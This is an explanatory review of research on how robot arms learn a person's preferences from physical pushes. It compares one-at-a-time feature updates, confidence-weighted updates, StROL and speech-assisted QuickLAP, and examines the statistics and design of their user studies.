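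### How the researchers measured learning

Losey and colleagues used four measures of what the robot knew at the end of a run:

- *Alignment* is the dot product of the true weights and the learned ones.
- *Final regret* is the regret of the path the robot would plan with its final weights.
- *Table error* is the difference between the table total on the ideal path and on the path the robot would plan with its final weights, ignoring the sign.
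- *Cup error* is the same difference for the cup's orientation.

Alignment is the hardest of these to interpret, because very different mistakes can produce the same value. Suppose that both true weights are 0.5.

| Hypothetical result | Table weight | Cup weight | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Cup weight too low | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Table weight too low | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
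| Table weight too high, cup ignored | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A robot that gives slightly too little weight to the cup gets the same alignment score as one that gives slightly too little to the table. A robot that ignores the cup can score as high as a perfect one, because the dot product, as Losey and colleagues define it, also grows with the size of the weights. Regret and the two feature errors avoid this problem because they depend on the path the weights produce.

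To describe the learning process, the researchers averaged the alignment over the whole run. They also counted the updates that moved a weight in the wrong direction and measured the total distance the weights travelled to reach their final values, which they call the length of the path through weight space. They measured regret, table error and cup error again for the motion the arm actually made, which includes the participant's pushes. They also recorded the total force people applied and the time they spent applying it.

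For each measure, an analysis of variance produced an F value, which compares the differences associated with the rule to the leftover variation between runs. A value near 1 means the rule made no visible difference. The analysis also tested whether the effect of the rule depended on the task, which is called an *interaction*. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

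### What the robot had learned by the end

The table below compares the results of one-at-a-time and all-at-once learning. The last column gives F(1,81) for the effect of the learning rule across both tasks, where Losey and colleagues report it.

| Measure | Task 1 (height wrong) | Task 2 (height and angle wrong) | F(1,81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of final weights | No significant difference | Better (p < .0001) | 29.86 |
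| Final regret | Not lower | Lower | |
| Cup error | Lower | Lower | 11.30 |
| Table error | Higher (p < .001) | Lower (p < .0001) | |
| Wrong-direction updates to cup weight | Fewer | Fewer | 44.91 |
| Wrong-direction updates to table weight | Fewer | Fewer | 22.02 |
| Path through weight space | Shorter (p < .0001) | Shorter, but not significantly | 26.82 |

In Task 2, one-at-a-time learning did better on all four measures of the final result, which is the study's strongest evidence for the rule. The one-at-a-time robot ended closer to the true objective even though it had two weights to learn and ignored part of every push. Its average alignment during the run was also better. The all-at-once robot's alignment dipped partway through the task, which Losey and colleagues attribute to people accidentally teaching the wrong thing and then having to undo it.

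How people divided their corrections could explain the result in Task 2. One-at-a-time learning suits people who fix the height and then the angle, but not people who correct both in one movement. Losey and colleagues do not report how often people did either, so this explanation is a guess.

In Task 1, one-at-a-time learning protected the cup weight, which was correct from the start, but its table error was significantly larger, and the table weight was the only one that needed to change. These two effects roughly cancel in the alignment measure, much as in the second and third rows of the hypothetical example, so alignment shows no significant difference between the methods.

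The ratio F / (F + 81) is a rough measure of the size of the rule's effect. It gives the rule's share of the variation that remains after the analysis accounts for differences between people, the task and the interaction. This share is about 27% for final alignment and 12% for cup error. These are substantial effects for an experiment with people, although most of the variation between runs had other causes.

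### Two measures that favour the rule automatically

The number of wrong-direction updates to the cup weight has the largest F value in the study, but part of the one-at-a-time robot's advantage on this measure comes from its rule of changing only one weight per timestep. If a person presses on the arm for 20 timesteps and disturbs both features each time, an all-at-once robot makes 40 changes to its weights and a one-at-a-time robot makes 20, so the second robot has fewer chances to make a wrong one.

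If both robots received exactly the same feature differences, the all-at-once robot would make every wrong update that the one-at-a-time robot made, so the one-at-a-time robot could never have the higher count. Even a robot that chose a feature by tossing a coin would make about half as many wrong updates as the all-at-once robot. Real pushes differ between the two conditions because people react to what the robot does, but one-at-a-time learning still has a large advantage on this count. It would be fairer to divide the wrong updates by all the updates, or to compare one-at-a-time learning with the coin toss.

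The length of the path through weight space has the same problem. A step that changes one weight can't be longer than a step that makes the same change and also alters the other weight. The difference in path length came mainly from the cup weight in Task 1, which should not have changed. This is useful evidence that the rule kept the robot from changing a weight that was already correct, but path length alone can't show that the robot learned, because a robot that never learned anything would have the shortest path.

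The better final weights are more convincing than the lower count of wrong updates, even though the count has the larger F value. The rule could lower the count just by making fewer updates, but in Task 2 a robot that learned too little would have ended with poor alignment and large errors in both features.

### The motion and the effort

The arm's motion improved much less clearly than its weights. Losey and colleagues found no significant difference between the rules in the regret of the executed motion when they combined the two tasks. They did find significant interactions between rule and task for regret, table error and cup error, which means the difference between the rules depended on the task. They don't say which rule did better in each task on these measures. The final weights suggest that one-at-a-time learning helped in Task 2 and either failed to help or did harm in Task 1,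 in which case the overall average would hide both effects.

The final weights can improve more than the motion because a weight learned near the end of the task has little path left to affect. The participant also holds the arm for part of the task, and if they keep the cup low by force, the executed path is low whatever the robot has learned. Better final weights would matter more if the robot repeated the task without help, but the study did not include such a repeat. The researchers instead calculated the path the robot would have planned with its final weights.

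The rule had no significant effect on force or interaction time either, although the noisy simulated person had needed fewer corrections and the researchers had predicted a similar reduction for people. People may have spent less time undoing mistakes but more time repeating pushes that the robot had partly ignored. They may also push for about as long whatever the robot learns, for example because they keep a hand on the arm until it reaches the table.

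The study could easily have missed a modest reduction in effort, so its result is compatible with either no reduction or a moderate one. An experiment that tests each of twelve people under both conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual differences, which is a large effect by the usual standards.

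### What the participants reported

After each condition, participants rated ten statements on a seven-point scale. Four were about whether the robot had updated the right aspects of the task. Three were about undoing, such as whether the participant had to re-teach something that the robot "started off knowing well". One was about whether the participant had succeeded in teaching the task, and two were about how easy it was to reverse a mistake.

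Participants rated one-at-a-time learning higher for correct updating (F(1,33) = 5.09, p = .031) and reported less undoing with it (F(1,33) = 10.35, p < .01). Their ratings of their own success did not differ significantly between the rules. Answers to the two questions about ease of undoing were not consistent enough for the researchers to combine them, and neither question showed a significant difference alone.

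The reports of less undoing match the lower number of wrong-direction updates, and they are useful because they do not depend on how the researchers counted updates. The rule seems to have made mistakes less common but not noticeably easier to reverse, although the simulation had suggested that a one-at-a-time robot's mistakes could also be easier to reverse.

However, participants knew which rule they were using, which could have influenced their answers. One statement was that the robot had wrongly updated its understanding of things the person did not want to change. Someone who has just heard that the robot changes only one thing at a time may disagree with this before touching the arm. The recorded updates are less open to this bias, although knowing the rule could still have changed how people pushed.

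Losey and colleagues conclude that participants "subjectively preferred" one-at-a-time learning. This slightly overstates the survey results, because the survey asked people to describe each robot but didn't ask which one they would rather use. People might have noticed fewer mistakes with one-at-a-time learning and still had no preference, especially since they felt about equally successful with both robots.

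### Why the height came out worse in Task 1

Losey and colleagues call the larger table error in Task 1 surprising. They hypothesize that learning one feature at a time becomes more useful as the teaching task becomes more complex, and they say it is not yet clear whether it is the better strategy when only one aspect of the objective is wrong. This hypothesis fits the results of the two tasks, but it does not explain how the table weight came to produce a worse path.

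The rule itself is a likely cause, because the robot discards the intended change whenever an accidental one is larger, as in the earlier calculation with made-up numbers. In Task 1, the robot would then ignore the drop in height, which was the only thing the person wanted to teach. An all-at-once robot would have learned from it.

The wrong-direction updates provide some indirect support. The one-at-a-time robot moved the table weight in the wrong direction less often in both tasks, so more wrong updates cannot explain its larger table error in Task 1, but missing updates in the right direction could. Table error has no sign, so the robot could also have learned to carry the cup too low, but this seems less likely because the rule gives it fewer chances to change the table weight.

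But the researchers calculated table error from a planned path, which depends on both weights, so the all-at-once robot's smaller table error may be partly a side effect of its larger cup error. If the robot had wrongly reduced the weight on the cup's orientation, its planner would have been freer to choose arm postures that lowered the cup but worsened its angle. Comparing the final table weights directly would help to distinguish this explanation from the one based on discarded updates.

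The recorded pushes could answer more of the question. The robot calculates the full feature difference at every timestep, so the researchers could count how often it detected a drop in height and ignored it. They could also feed the same pushes to both rules and compare the resulting weights. This would only approximate how much intended change the one-at-a-time rule discarded, because people would have pushed differently if the robot had responded differently. Losey and colleagues do not report either analysis.

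Discarded updates would also help explain why Task 2 did not show the same loss. In Task 1 the cup weight was already correct, so the robot learned nothing useful from a timestep when it chose to update that weight. In Task 2 the cup weight was also wrong. If a downward push happened to turn the cup towards the right angle, the robot could update the cup weight instead of the feature the person meant to correct and still learn something it needed. Choosing the wrong feature may therefore have done less harm in Task 2, for a reason that has little to do with complexity in general.

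These possibilities are hard to separate because the study included only one task of each kind. The tasks differed in how many weights were wrong, which weights were wrong, and how the arm held the cup at the start. A task in which only the cup weight was wrong would have helped. If the rule had produced a larger cup error there, discarded updates would be the natural explanation for both losses. If it had done well, the problem might lie with the table feature, for example because the scaling made changes in height look too small next to changes in angle.

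### How the first report summarised the results

The abstract of the 2018 paper, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI reprinted, summarises the results more favourably than the later article does. It says that people teaching one feature at a time "perform better, especially in tasks that require changing multiple features". The word "especially" suggests that they also did somewhat better when only one feature was wrong.

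In the 2021 article, Losey and colleagues write that the rule did not improve task performance when only one aspect was wrong, and that it hindered learning of the weight that needed correcting. They say their two main predictions, one about performance and one about people's impressions, were only partly supported. This later wording is a better guide to the results. The abstract does not mention that one-at-a-time learning did worse at the one thing people were trying to teach in Task 1.

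### Small numbers and many tests

The degrees of freedom show roughly how much data the study contained. The 81 in F(1,81) fits 96 runs, minus 12 for the participants and 3 for the rule, the task and their interaction. That would mean each person made two attempts in each condition. The 33 in the survey results fits 48 questionnaires in the same way, one per person in each condition.

Several runs by the same person are weaker evidence than the same number of runs by different people. The analysis accounts for some people being better teachers overall, but its 81 degrees of freedom suggest that it does not account for the rule helping some people more than others. If three participants happened to suit one-at-a-time learning, each would contribute several runs favoring it. A more cautious analysis would first average each person's results under each rule, leaving 11 degrees of freedom. An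 effect would then need an F value above 4.84 to reach the 5% level, compared with 3.96 at 81 degrees of freedom. Most of the reported values are well above both thresholds, but they would shrink in this analysis if people differed much in how they responded to the rule.

The researchers also tested many outcomes. The article defines at least 14 performance measures, and testing each for an effect of the rule and for an interaction makes 28 tests. If the rule did nothing, one or two of these would still be expected to fall below p = .05 by chance. A strict correction for 28 tests lowers the threshold to about .0018. The p-values for the better alignment in Task 2 and the larger table error in Task 1 are well below this threshold, and the p-value for the lower cup error is just below it, at about .0012. Chance is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the unfavourable table result while accepting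 the favourable alignment result.

The survey results are less secure. The researchers ran five tests of the rule, on two combined scales and three single questions, so the same correction gives a threshold of .01. The result for undoing meets that threshold, but the result for correct updating does not.

### People who knew the rule

Explaining the rules to participants may have helped one-at-a-time learning more than it helped learning from every change at once. Participants who knew that the robot would learn only from the largest change could exaggerate the movement they cared about or fix one thing at a time. Those who knew that it would learn from everything could only push more precisely, which is difficult with a seven-jointed arm. It therefore isn't clear how well one-at-a-time learning would work for people who haven't been told the rule.

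In a home or a factory, many people would get no explanation of the rule or would forget it. A follow-up study could tell some participants nothing about the rule, or tell them that the robot was using the other one. If the advantage in Task 2 disappeared, it would have come largely from how people adapted their teaching. The rule would still be useful, but its designers would have to make sure that people understood it.

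Eleven of the twelve participants had technical backgrounds, so they may have found it easier than most people to think of a movement as a set of separate features. They were new to this robot, which makes the study relevant to beginners, but only to those with technical backgrounds.

The participants also did not have to decide whether a correction was needed, which people sometimes misjudged in the study by Wang and colleagues. Every run in the Berkeley study started with a wrong objective, and the participants had just seen what was wrong with it, so the study does not test how either rule responds to needless pushes.

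### Two familiar features and no timing

Losey and colleagues deliberately chose features that people could easily understand. Anyone can see that a cup is too high or tilted, and can roughly tell which movement would fix it. The researchers acknowledge that some features in practical objectives may not be intuitive.

Features that people do not think about could be a particular problem for one-at-a-time learning. Suppose the robot also has a feature for the height of its elbow. A person trying to lower the cup may not mean to move the elbow, but pressing down on the arm could change the elbow's height more than any other feature. The robot would then keep updating the elbow weight and discarding the change in the cup's height. The person would see that the cup was still too high without knowing why the pushes had failed. With all-at-once learning, the elbow weight would also be wrong, but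 the cup would at least come down.

The study also did not test preferences about speed or timing, although one of the features is called "velocity", which Losey and colleagues define as the length of the trajectory. For example, a participant could not teach the robot to slow down near a person or to wait before putting the cup down. Bajcsy and colleagues had already listed preferences about timing as an open problem in their February 2018 blog post.

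Preferences about timing do not fit easily into the method because the robot interprets a push by bending its planned path. Someone who holds the arm back may want it to move more slowly along the same path, but the robot will look for a path with a different shape. Losey and colleagues suggest that handling timing may require the robot to go back to reasoning about which action to take in each situation, instead of comparing whole trajectories. Their method avoids that calculation because it is too slow to run while a person is pushing the arm.

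## Later rules that give less weight to doubtful corrections

A robot that learns one feature at a time changes a weight after every push, even if the person pushed for a reason that none of its features describes. Two later methods let the robot learn less, or something different, from such a push. With both methods, the person only has to push the arm as before.

### Whether any known feature explains the push

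Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm because it is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for closeness to the table, which the push also happens to change. The robot wrongly learns to stay near the table. If closeness to the table is its only feature, all-at-once and one-at-a-time learning make the same mistake.

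The robot can detect the mistake from the person's effort. Someone who only wanted the arm lower would push straight down. If the person pushed mostly sideways and the arm dropped a little, a much lighter push straight down would have lowered it just as far. Bobu and colleagues conclude that the person probably meant to correct something else, or "possibly nothing at all", and that the robot should learn less from the push.

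With these rules, the robot infers whether the person meant to change any of its features, whereas in one-at-a-time learning it assumes that the person meant to change one and infers which.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes the method more fully and extends it to complete demonstrations. The paper calls the robot's trust in its interpretation *situational confidence*, written β.

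#### The confidence estimate

The robot first computes the corrected trajectory and its feature totals, as before. It then searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same totals, and compares the two:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, written as a list of k forces or torques, and u* is the smallest push with the same effect on the features. ‖u‖² is the sum of the squares of u's entries and measures effort. The constant λ sets how much people are assumed to mind effort. If the person wasted little effort, the denominator is small and the confidence is high.

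The formula comes from a model in which the person first decides on the feature totals and then chooses a push that achieves them, with wasteful pushes less likely than efficient ones. The person pushes at random when β is zero and wastes nothing when β is very large. The estimate is the value of β that makes the observed push most probable.

As a made-up example, suppose a push has only a downward part and a sideways part, the robot's only feature is closeness to the table, and λ is 1.

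| Push | Downward force | Sideways force | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly down | 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Mostly sideways | 3 | 4 | 25 | 9 | 0.06 |
| Mostly sideways, but light | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 6.25 |

The first two rows come out as intended. The last row shows a weakness, because the estimate depends on how hard the person pushes as well as on the direction. A light sideways touch gets higher confidence than a firm push almost straight down. One light touch does little damage because it hardly changes the features, but a person who leans gently on the arm for several seconds could accidentally teach the robot something. The ratio of the two efforts would not have this problem.

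#### From confidence to a smaller update

The robot converts β into a probability q that the push concerned a known feature. For this it needs calibration data, which are β values from pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then scales the all-at-once update by a factor c between 0 and 1:

new weights = old weights + αcΔΦ

c = A / (A + B)

A = q · exp(new weights · ΔΦ)

B = (1 − q) · (ν/π)^(k/2) · exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

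Bobu and colleagues write the update with a minus sign because their weights measure costs. A is large when the push probably concerned a known feature and the corrected path scores well. B is large when the push probably concerned something else. In that case the model treats the feature changes as random scatter around the planned values, and ν sets how narrow the scatter is. The new weights appear on both sides of the equation, so the robot must solve it numerically. The robot makes the full all-at-once update when q is 1 and learns nothing when q is 0.

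Suppose closeness to the table changes by 0.30, the old weight is 0, α is 0.5, and ν equals π, which makes the constant in B equal to 1. All-at-once learning would raise the weight by 0.15. Under this rule, the robot raises it by about 0.14 when q is 90% and by about 0.02 when q is 10%.

The scatter model makes the robot give too much weight to large changes. In the same example with q at 10%, c is about 0.13. If the change in closeness doubles to 0.60, c rises to about 0.27, because random scatter is unlikely to produce so large a change. The robot therefore discounts a large accidental change less than a small one, which is also the main weakness of one-at-a-time learning.

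#### Several features in one push

A single confidence value for the whole push would not stop the robot from learning from the cup's unintended tilt. If the robot has features for both height and tilt, the smallest push that produces both changes is close to the push the person made, so the confidence would be high and the robot would learn from both changes.

Bobu and colleagues noticed that people tend to correct more than one feature by accident, so they estimate confidence separately for each feature. The person used much more effort than the light twist needed to produce the tilt, so the confidence for tilt is low. The confidence for height stays high if the person pushed mostly downwards. The update formula in both papers has only one factor c, but separate estimates would give each weight its own factor.

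In this form the method has two advantages over one-at-a-time learning. The robot can update several weights, one weight or none, and the confidence estimate does not depend on how the designer scales the features, because multiplying a feature by ten leaves the smallest push unchanged. The factor c still depends on the scale through ΔΦ.

The method has trouble with a push that deliberately corrects two features, because when the robot considers one feature, the effort spent on the other looks wasted. If a person lowers and turns a cup in one push, the robot's confidence falls for both height and tilt, although the person meant to change both.

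Feature coupling causes the opposite error. If one movement is an efficient way to change two features, the robot will be confident about both. Bobu and colleagues saw this in their 2020 experiments with demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from the body. From one starting position, its confidence was correctly low for every possible objective. From another, some people's paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot became confident that they were trying to avoid it. Its confidence was low again for the paths that didn't stay clear of the laptop, so varied inputs can reveal the mistake. But a robot that learns during a short task may only get one or two pushes.

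### Tests of the confidence method

#### Calibration

To collect the calibration data, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 other people to correct a seven-jointed JACO arm as it carried a cup. Each person intervened once per run and deliberately changed one property (the distance from the table, the distance from the person or the angle of the cup). The robot did not learn during these runs. The researchers later calculated β as if the robot had known about different sets of features, so the same push could be explained in one calculation and unexplained in another.

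Confidence (β) was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = .0017). When it did not, β was close to zero, but the push still changed the known features enough that an all-at-once robot would have learned from the changes. These real pushes are direct evidence that people change features they are not trying to change.

Knowing the feature accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in β, by the rough measure F / (F + 521), so the significant result does not show that the robot can classify single pushes reliably. The 2% probably understates how useful the estimate is, because β varied widely among the explained pushes and a robot mainly needs to recognise values near zero. But many explained pushes also had low values, and the robot will learn too little from those.

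#### The user study

Another group of 12 people, 10 of them with technical backgrounds, then taught the robot while it was learning. None had used the arm before. Each person used both all-at-once learning and the confidence method, in random order, on four tasks.

| Task | What was wrong | Did the robot have a feature for it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup too high | Yes |
| 2 | Cup too high | No |
| 3 | Cup at the wrong angle | Yes |
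| 4 | Cup at the wrong angle | No |

As in the earlier study of one-at-a-time learning, participants first saw the faulty path and the desired one. This time they did not know how the two methods worked, so the comparison is fairer in that respect. They did one practice round and two recorded rounds with each method on each task, for a total of 192 recorded runs.

Bobu and colleagues measured regret as the difference in feature values between the desired path and the path the arm followed. In Tasks 2 and 4, where the robot lacked the relevant feature, regret was significantly lower with the confidence method (p = .001). Tasks 1 and 3 showed no sign of a difference (p = .9991). The weights also moved a shorter distance in Tasks 2 and 4 (p = .0025), although smaller updates tend to shorten that distance automatically.

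The results for regret are more persuasive, but the study did not include a robot that never learned. In Tasks 2 and 4 there was nothing useful to learn, so a robot that ignored every push might have done as well. Tasks 1 and 3 provide the necessary check, because a robot that ignored every push should have done badly there. In those tasks, the confidence method did about as well as all-at-once learning.

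Participants also reported less unintended learning with the confidence method. The papers give F(1,7) = 9.15 and p = .0046 for this result, but these are inconsistent, since that F value gives a p-value of about .019. The difference is significant at the 5% level with either p-value. Ratings of how well the robot completed and understood the task did not differ significantly.

The study shows that giving less weight to doubtful pushes can be better than trusting all of them, but it did not compare this approach with learning one feature at a time.

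Bobu and colleagues also point out that confidence becomes less informative as a robot gets more features. With enough features, some combination will explain almost any push, and the robot will mistake a missing feature for slight clumsiness by the person. They add that low confidence can also mean the model of how people push is wrong. For example, people demonstrating a preference for keeping the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the best path under the robot's feature lowered it immediately. The robot therefore could not clearly identify the preference from a single demonstration, although it had the right feature.

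### Whether a push moves the weights closer to the truth

Lower confidence in a correction makes a harmful update smaller, but the robot still does not know what the person meant. In StROL (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning), Mehta and colleagues change the direction of the update as well as its size. The work appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024.

They treat the robot's weights as a *dynamical system*, meaning a set of quantities that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The person's true weights are the point where the system should come to rest. Let e be the error, which is the true weights minus the current ones, and let g be the direction in which the learning rule moves the weights after a push. The new weights are the old ones plus αg, so the error becomes e − αg. The push reduces the error if

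α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0

The left side equals the squared error after the update minus the squared error before it. Mehta and colleagues call the set of human inputs that satisfy this condition the *basin of attraction*. One such push only brings the weights closer to their true values, so later pushes must also satisfy the condition for the weights to reach them.

An update can fail the condition in two ways. It can point away from the true weights, which makes e · g negative or zero, or it can point in the right direction but go too far. Suppose only the table weight is wrong, it is 0.1 too low, and α is 0.5. A push that changes closeness by 0.5 raises the weight by 0.25, leaving it 0.15 too high. One-at-a-time learning doesn't prevent this, because the robot has already chosen the right feature. Mehta and colleagues describe a similar case in which a person pushes too hard and the robot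 switches back and forth between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it.

#### The condition applied to two pushes

We can also use the condition to compare the older rules on individual pushes. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The table weight is 0.5 too low and the cup weight is correct, so e = (0.5, 0), and α is 0.5. The change in height is larger than the accidental tilt in the first push and smaller in the second.

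| Feature difference ΔΦ | Rule | Direction g | Change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, −0.12) | All-at-once | (0.30, −0.12) | −0.124 |
| (0.30, −0.12) | One-at-a-time | (0.30, 0) | −0.128 |
| (0.15, −0.20) | All-at-once | (0.15, −0.20) | −0.059 |
| (0.15, −0.20) | One-at-a-time | (0, −0.20) | +0.010 |

Both rules do well on the first push, with one-at-a-time learning slightly better. On the second push, the one-at-a-time robot picks the wrong feature and its error grows, while the all-at-once robot still improves because it learns some of the intended change along with the unintended one.

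The benefit of choosing the right feature is small after the first push but grows when the push is repeated, because the accidental tilt adds up. The squared error starts at 0.25 under both methods. After three pushes, it is 0.035 under all-at-once learning and 0.0025 under one-at-a-time learning.

An ideal correction to the second push would remove the tilt and keep the change in height, which gives g = (0.15, 0) and a change of −0.069. This is better than what either rule gives, but a robot would need a reason to believe that the smaller change was the intended one.

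#### Training the correction

The robot cannot check the condition while it works, because calculating e requires the true weights. Mehta and colleagues therefore use simulated people, whose true weights they know, to train a neural network before the robot meets anyone. The network's output is a correction, ĝ, which the robot adds to the original direction g. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a situation, a set of current weights and a set of true weights. The true weights come from a *prior*, which is a description of the preferences that people are likely to have.
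2. Find the ideal push, which would bring the weights as close as possible to the true ones under the original rule.
3. Add random noise, and a steady bias if the designer expects one, to imitate a person's mistakes.
4. Calculate the left side of the condition for the combined direction g + ĝ, and add up the results over many simulated pushes.
5. Adjust the network to make the total smaller.

Training for the user study took about 45 minutes on an eight-core computer, according to VT-Collab's *StROL RAL*, the method's code repository.

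The network learns to reduce the total squared error, which is not quite the same as maximizing the number of pushes that satisfy the condition. It can increase the error slightly after some pushes if this greatly reduces the error after others. If nothing limited the correction, the best possible network would move the weights straight to the average of all the true weights that could have led to such a push in training. If the prior contains only two likely preferences, a push that points weakly towards one of them can then move the weights most of the way there.

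This is why the method can work so well, and also why it depends on the designer's assumptions. Suppose a robot is trained to expect that people want it either to reach a plate and avoid a cup, or to reach the cup and avoid the plate. It then needs very little evidence to choose between the two, but someone who wants it to avoid both may have trouble teaching it that. Mehta and colleagues limit this risk by keeping the correction no larger than the original update. The correction can then cancel the update or turn it by less than a right angle, but cannot reverse it.

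The designer must provide a prior over preferences, a model of human error, or preferably both. Mehta and colleagues wrote the priors by hand in their experiments. They report that the method still outperformed the older rules when the prior was accurate but the model of error was not, and when there was no prior but the model of error was accurate. According to the repository, in the case without a prior, the method was trained on a steady bias and tested on the same kind of bias plus random noise.

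### How the rules compared in simulation

Mehta and colleagues ran experiments comparing StROL with all-at-once learning, one-at-a-time learning and the confidence method. VT-Collab gives the average regret for the earlier simulation with 100 simulated people, a cup and a plate.

| Simulated people | All-at-once | One-at-a-time | Confidence method | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pushes | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
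| Same noise as in training (25%) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 50% noise and 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Preferences that do not match the prior | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The percentages are the size of the errors relative to the largest possible push. StROL had significantly lower regret than the older rules in the first three rows. In the last row, where its prior was wrong, the differences were not significant.

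The results fit the idea that one-at-a-time learning filters out accidental changes but learns slowly. On average, it did slightly worse than all-at-once learning when people pushed perfectly or with moderate noise, and much better when they pushed badly. If the spreads listed in the repository are standard deviations, the gap for bad pushes is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two gaps could easily be due to chance.

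StROL's lead also reflects information that the other rules did not have, because the simulated people in the first three rows had preferences from the same prior that the researchers used to train it. The small and uncertain advantage in the last row better indicates how StROL would perform with someone whose preferences the designer had not anticipated.

A second simulation, in which a robot car had to predict what a human driver behind it would do, gave similar results. StROL had the lowest average error when drivers behaved as they had in training (0.31, against 0.51 for one-at-a-time learning). With 50% noise and bias, all the rules had errors of about 1.1.

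Mehta and colleagues also tried a network that replaced the original rule instead of correcting it. With the arm, its regret was 3.69 under the training conditions, about 20 times that of all-at-once learning. Comparing the features of the corrected and uncorrected motion evidently gives the robot information that the network could not easily learn on its own.

### The StROL user study

Twelve people from the Virginia Tech community then taught a seven-jointed Franka Emika arm to carry a cup across a table that held a plate and a pitcher of water. They used StROL, one-at-a-time learning and the confidence method, but not all-at-once learning. In Task 1, they taught the arm to approach the plate, stay low and avoid the pitcher. Task 2 added the angle of the cup. In Task 3, the arm had to keep the cup upright and move away from the plate, the pitcher and the table. The robot started each trial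 with random weights. It had three features in Task 1 and four in the others, more than the two learnable weights in the Berkeley study of one-at-a-time learning.

| Average over the three tasks | One-at-a-time | Confidence method | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.90 | 2.42 | 1.03 |
| Time spent correcting (seconds) | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.38 |

StROL had significantly lower regret and shorter correction times than both other rules. Participants also rated it as more intuitive and thought it learned better. With the other rules, some people corrected the robot for a long time without much improvement, and some gave up after a few corrections. A short correction time can therefore mean that the person gave up, so regret is the more useful measure here.

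One-at-a-time learning had about twice the regret of the confidence method, although the article does not report a test of that difference. The tasks were hard for a rule that changes only one weight per update, because the random starting weights could leave three or four weights wrong and people spent only a couple of seconds correcting the robot in each trial. This result goes against Losey and colleagues' hypothesis that the rule becomes more useful in more complex tasks, but does not refute it, because they were comparing the rule with all-at-once learning, which this study left out.

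The comparison is not ideal for the confidence method either. Bobu and colleagues designed the method for cases where a person tries to teach something the robot has no feature for, but in this study the robot had a feature for everything participants had to teach. Mehta and colleagues also describe the method as ignoring inputs that match none of the features, whereas the original reduces the update gradually.

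StROL again had an advantage because its prior contained three or four likely preferences, including the correct ones for Tasks 1 and 2 but not Task 3. Mehta and colleagues say that regret was consistently lower with StROL across participants and tasks, but they give averages only for the three tasks together, so the size of its advantage in Task 3 is unclear.

The robot also took about two to four seconds to update its weights after a correction, longer than people spent correcting it on average. The delay was similar for all three rules. Participants may often have finished pushing before they could feel what the robot had learned, which would make mistakes harder to notice and undo under any of the rules.

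### Work that followed

The two methods date from 2018 to 2024, and researchers have also looked for information that a single push does not contain. In 2020, Bobu and colleagues already wanted to do more than reduce learning when confidence was low, for example by switching to a richer set of features. Later work lets the person teach a missing feature separately. Li and colleagues' 2021 method instead combines evidence from several pushes.

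Research on corrections still cites the older methods. Ngui and colleagues cite both StROL and the 2020 version of the confidence method in their 2026 work on moving objects instead of the arm. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), which is about using targeted explanations to repair a robot's mistaken objective, cites both papers on the confidence method. Wang and colleagues also cite both papers in their work on the timing of corrections.

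## Using speech to say which feature was meant

The rules so far infer the person's intention from the push alone. People can also talk while they push. If a push both lowers and tilts a cup, a single word such as "lower" would show that the person only meant to lower it. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose a method that learns from a push and a spoken remark together. The first version was about driving. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2026) added tests with a robot arm and presented the revised paper at Robotics: Science and Systems.

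Speech can clarify which feature a person meant to change with a push, but it can leave out other details. "Lower" names the feature but not the distance, and "Stay away!" doesn't name the object to avoid. The push shows roughly how far the person wants the robot to move, and often what they want it to move away from.

### What the language model returns

The robot computes the feature difference ΔΦ from the push as before. It then sends the remark to a large language model (GPT-4o in the experiments), along with ΔΦ, the current weights and a description of the surroundings.

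The model responds to two requests. For the first, it returns a *mask*, with a 1 for each feature the remark is about and a 0 for every other feature. The prompt includes a warning that a feature may be irrelevant even if it changed a lot, whereas one-at-a-time learning treats the largest change as the intended one. For the second request, the model gives each feature a *proposed shift* (how far and in which direction to move its weight) and a *confidence* between 0 and 1.

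The requests are separate because a remark can show which features matter without showing how much they matter. If someone says "Stay away!" near a car and a traffic cone, the mask should include both, but the shifts should be small and the confidence moderate. If they say "Stay away from cones", the mask should include only the cone, with a larger shift and higher confidence.

### How the answers enter the update

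Let x be the change in one feature's weight. The robot chooses the x that makes this expression largest:

xΔΦ − x²/(2v) − (x − μ)²/(2s)

The first term comes from the push and grows as the weight moves in the same direction as the feature. The second penalizes moving away from the current weight, and the third penalizes departing from the proposed shift μ. In Bayesian terms, the second term represents the robot's prior belief about the weight, and the third represents the evidence from the remark. Both are bell curves, with variances v and s.

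The mask sets v:

v = α(r + ε)

Here r is the feature's entry in the mask, α is the step size, and ε is a small leak. If r is 1, v is about α and the weight can move. If r is 0, v is close to zero and the weight hardly moves.

The confidence m sets s:

s = k²(1 − m)² / (m + δ)²

The constant k sets how strongly confidence matters, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. High confidence makes s small, so the proposed shift counts for a lot. The solution for x is

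x = (sΔΦ + μ) / (s/v + 1)

When s is very small, x is close to μ and the robot mostly follows the words, but when s is very large, x is close to vΔΦ and the robot mostly follows the push.

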